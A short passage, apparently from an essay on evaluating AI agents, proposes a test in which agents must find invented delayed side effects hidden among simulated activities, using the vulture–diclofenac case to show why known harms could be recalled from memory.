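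A better test would hide delayed side effects among hundreds of simulated activities, give the agents noisy and incomplete records, and not tell them which outcomes get worse. Researchers could then count how many of the harms the agents found, how long they took, and how many harmless activities they blamed. They would have to invent the harms, because a model that has read about the decline of India's vultures could name diclofenac as the cause from memory.
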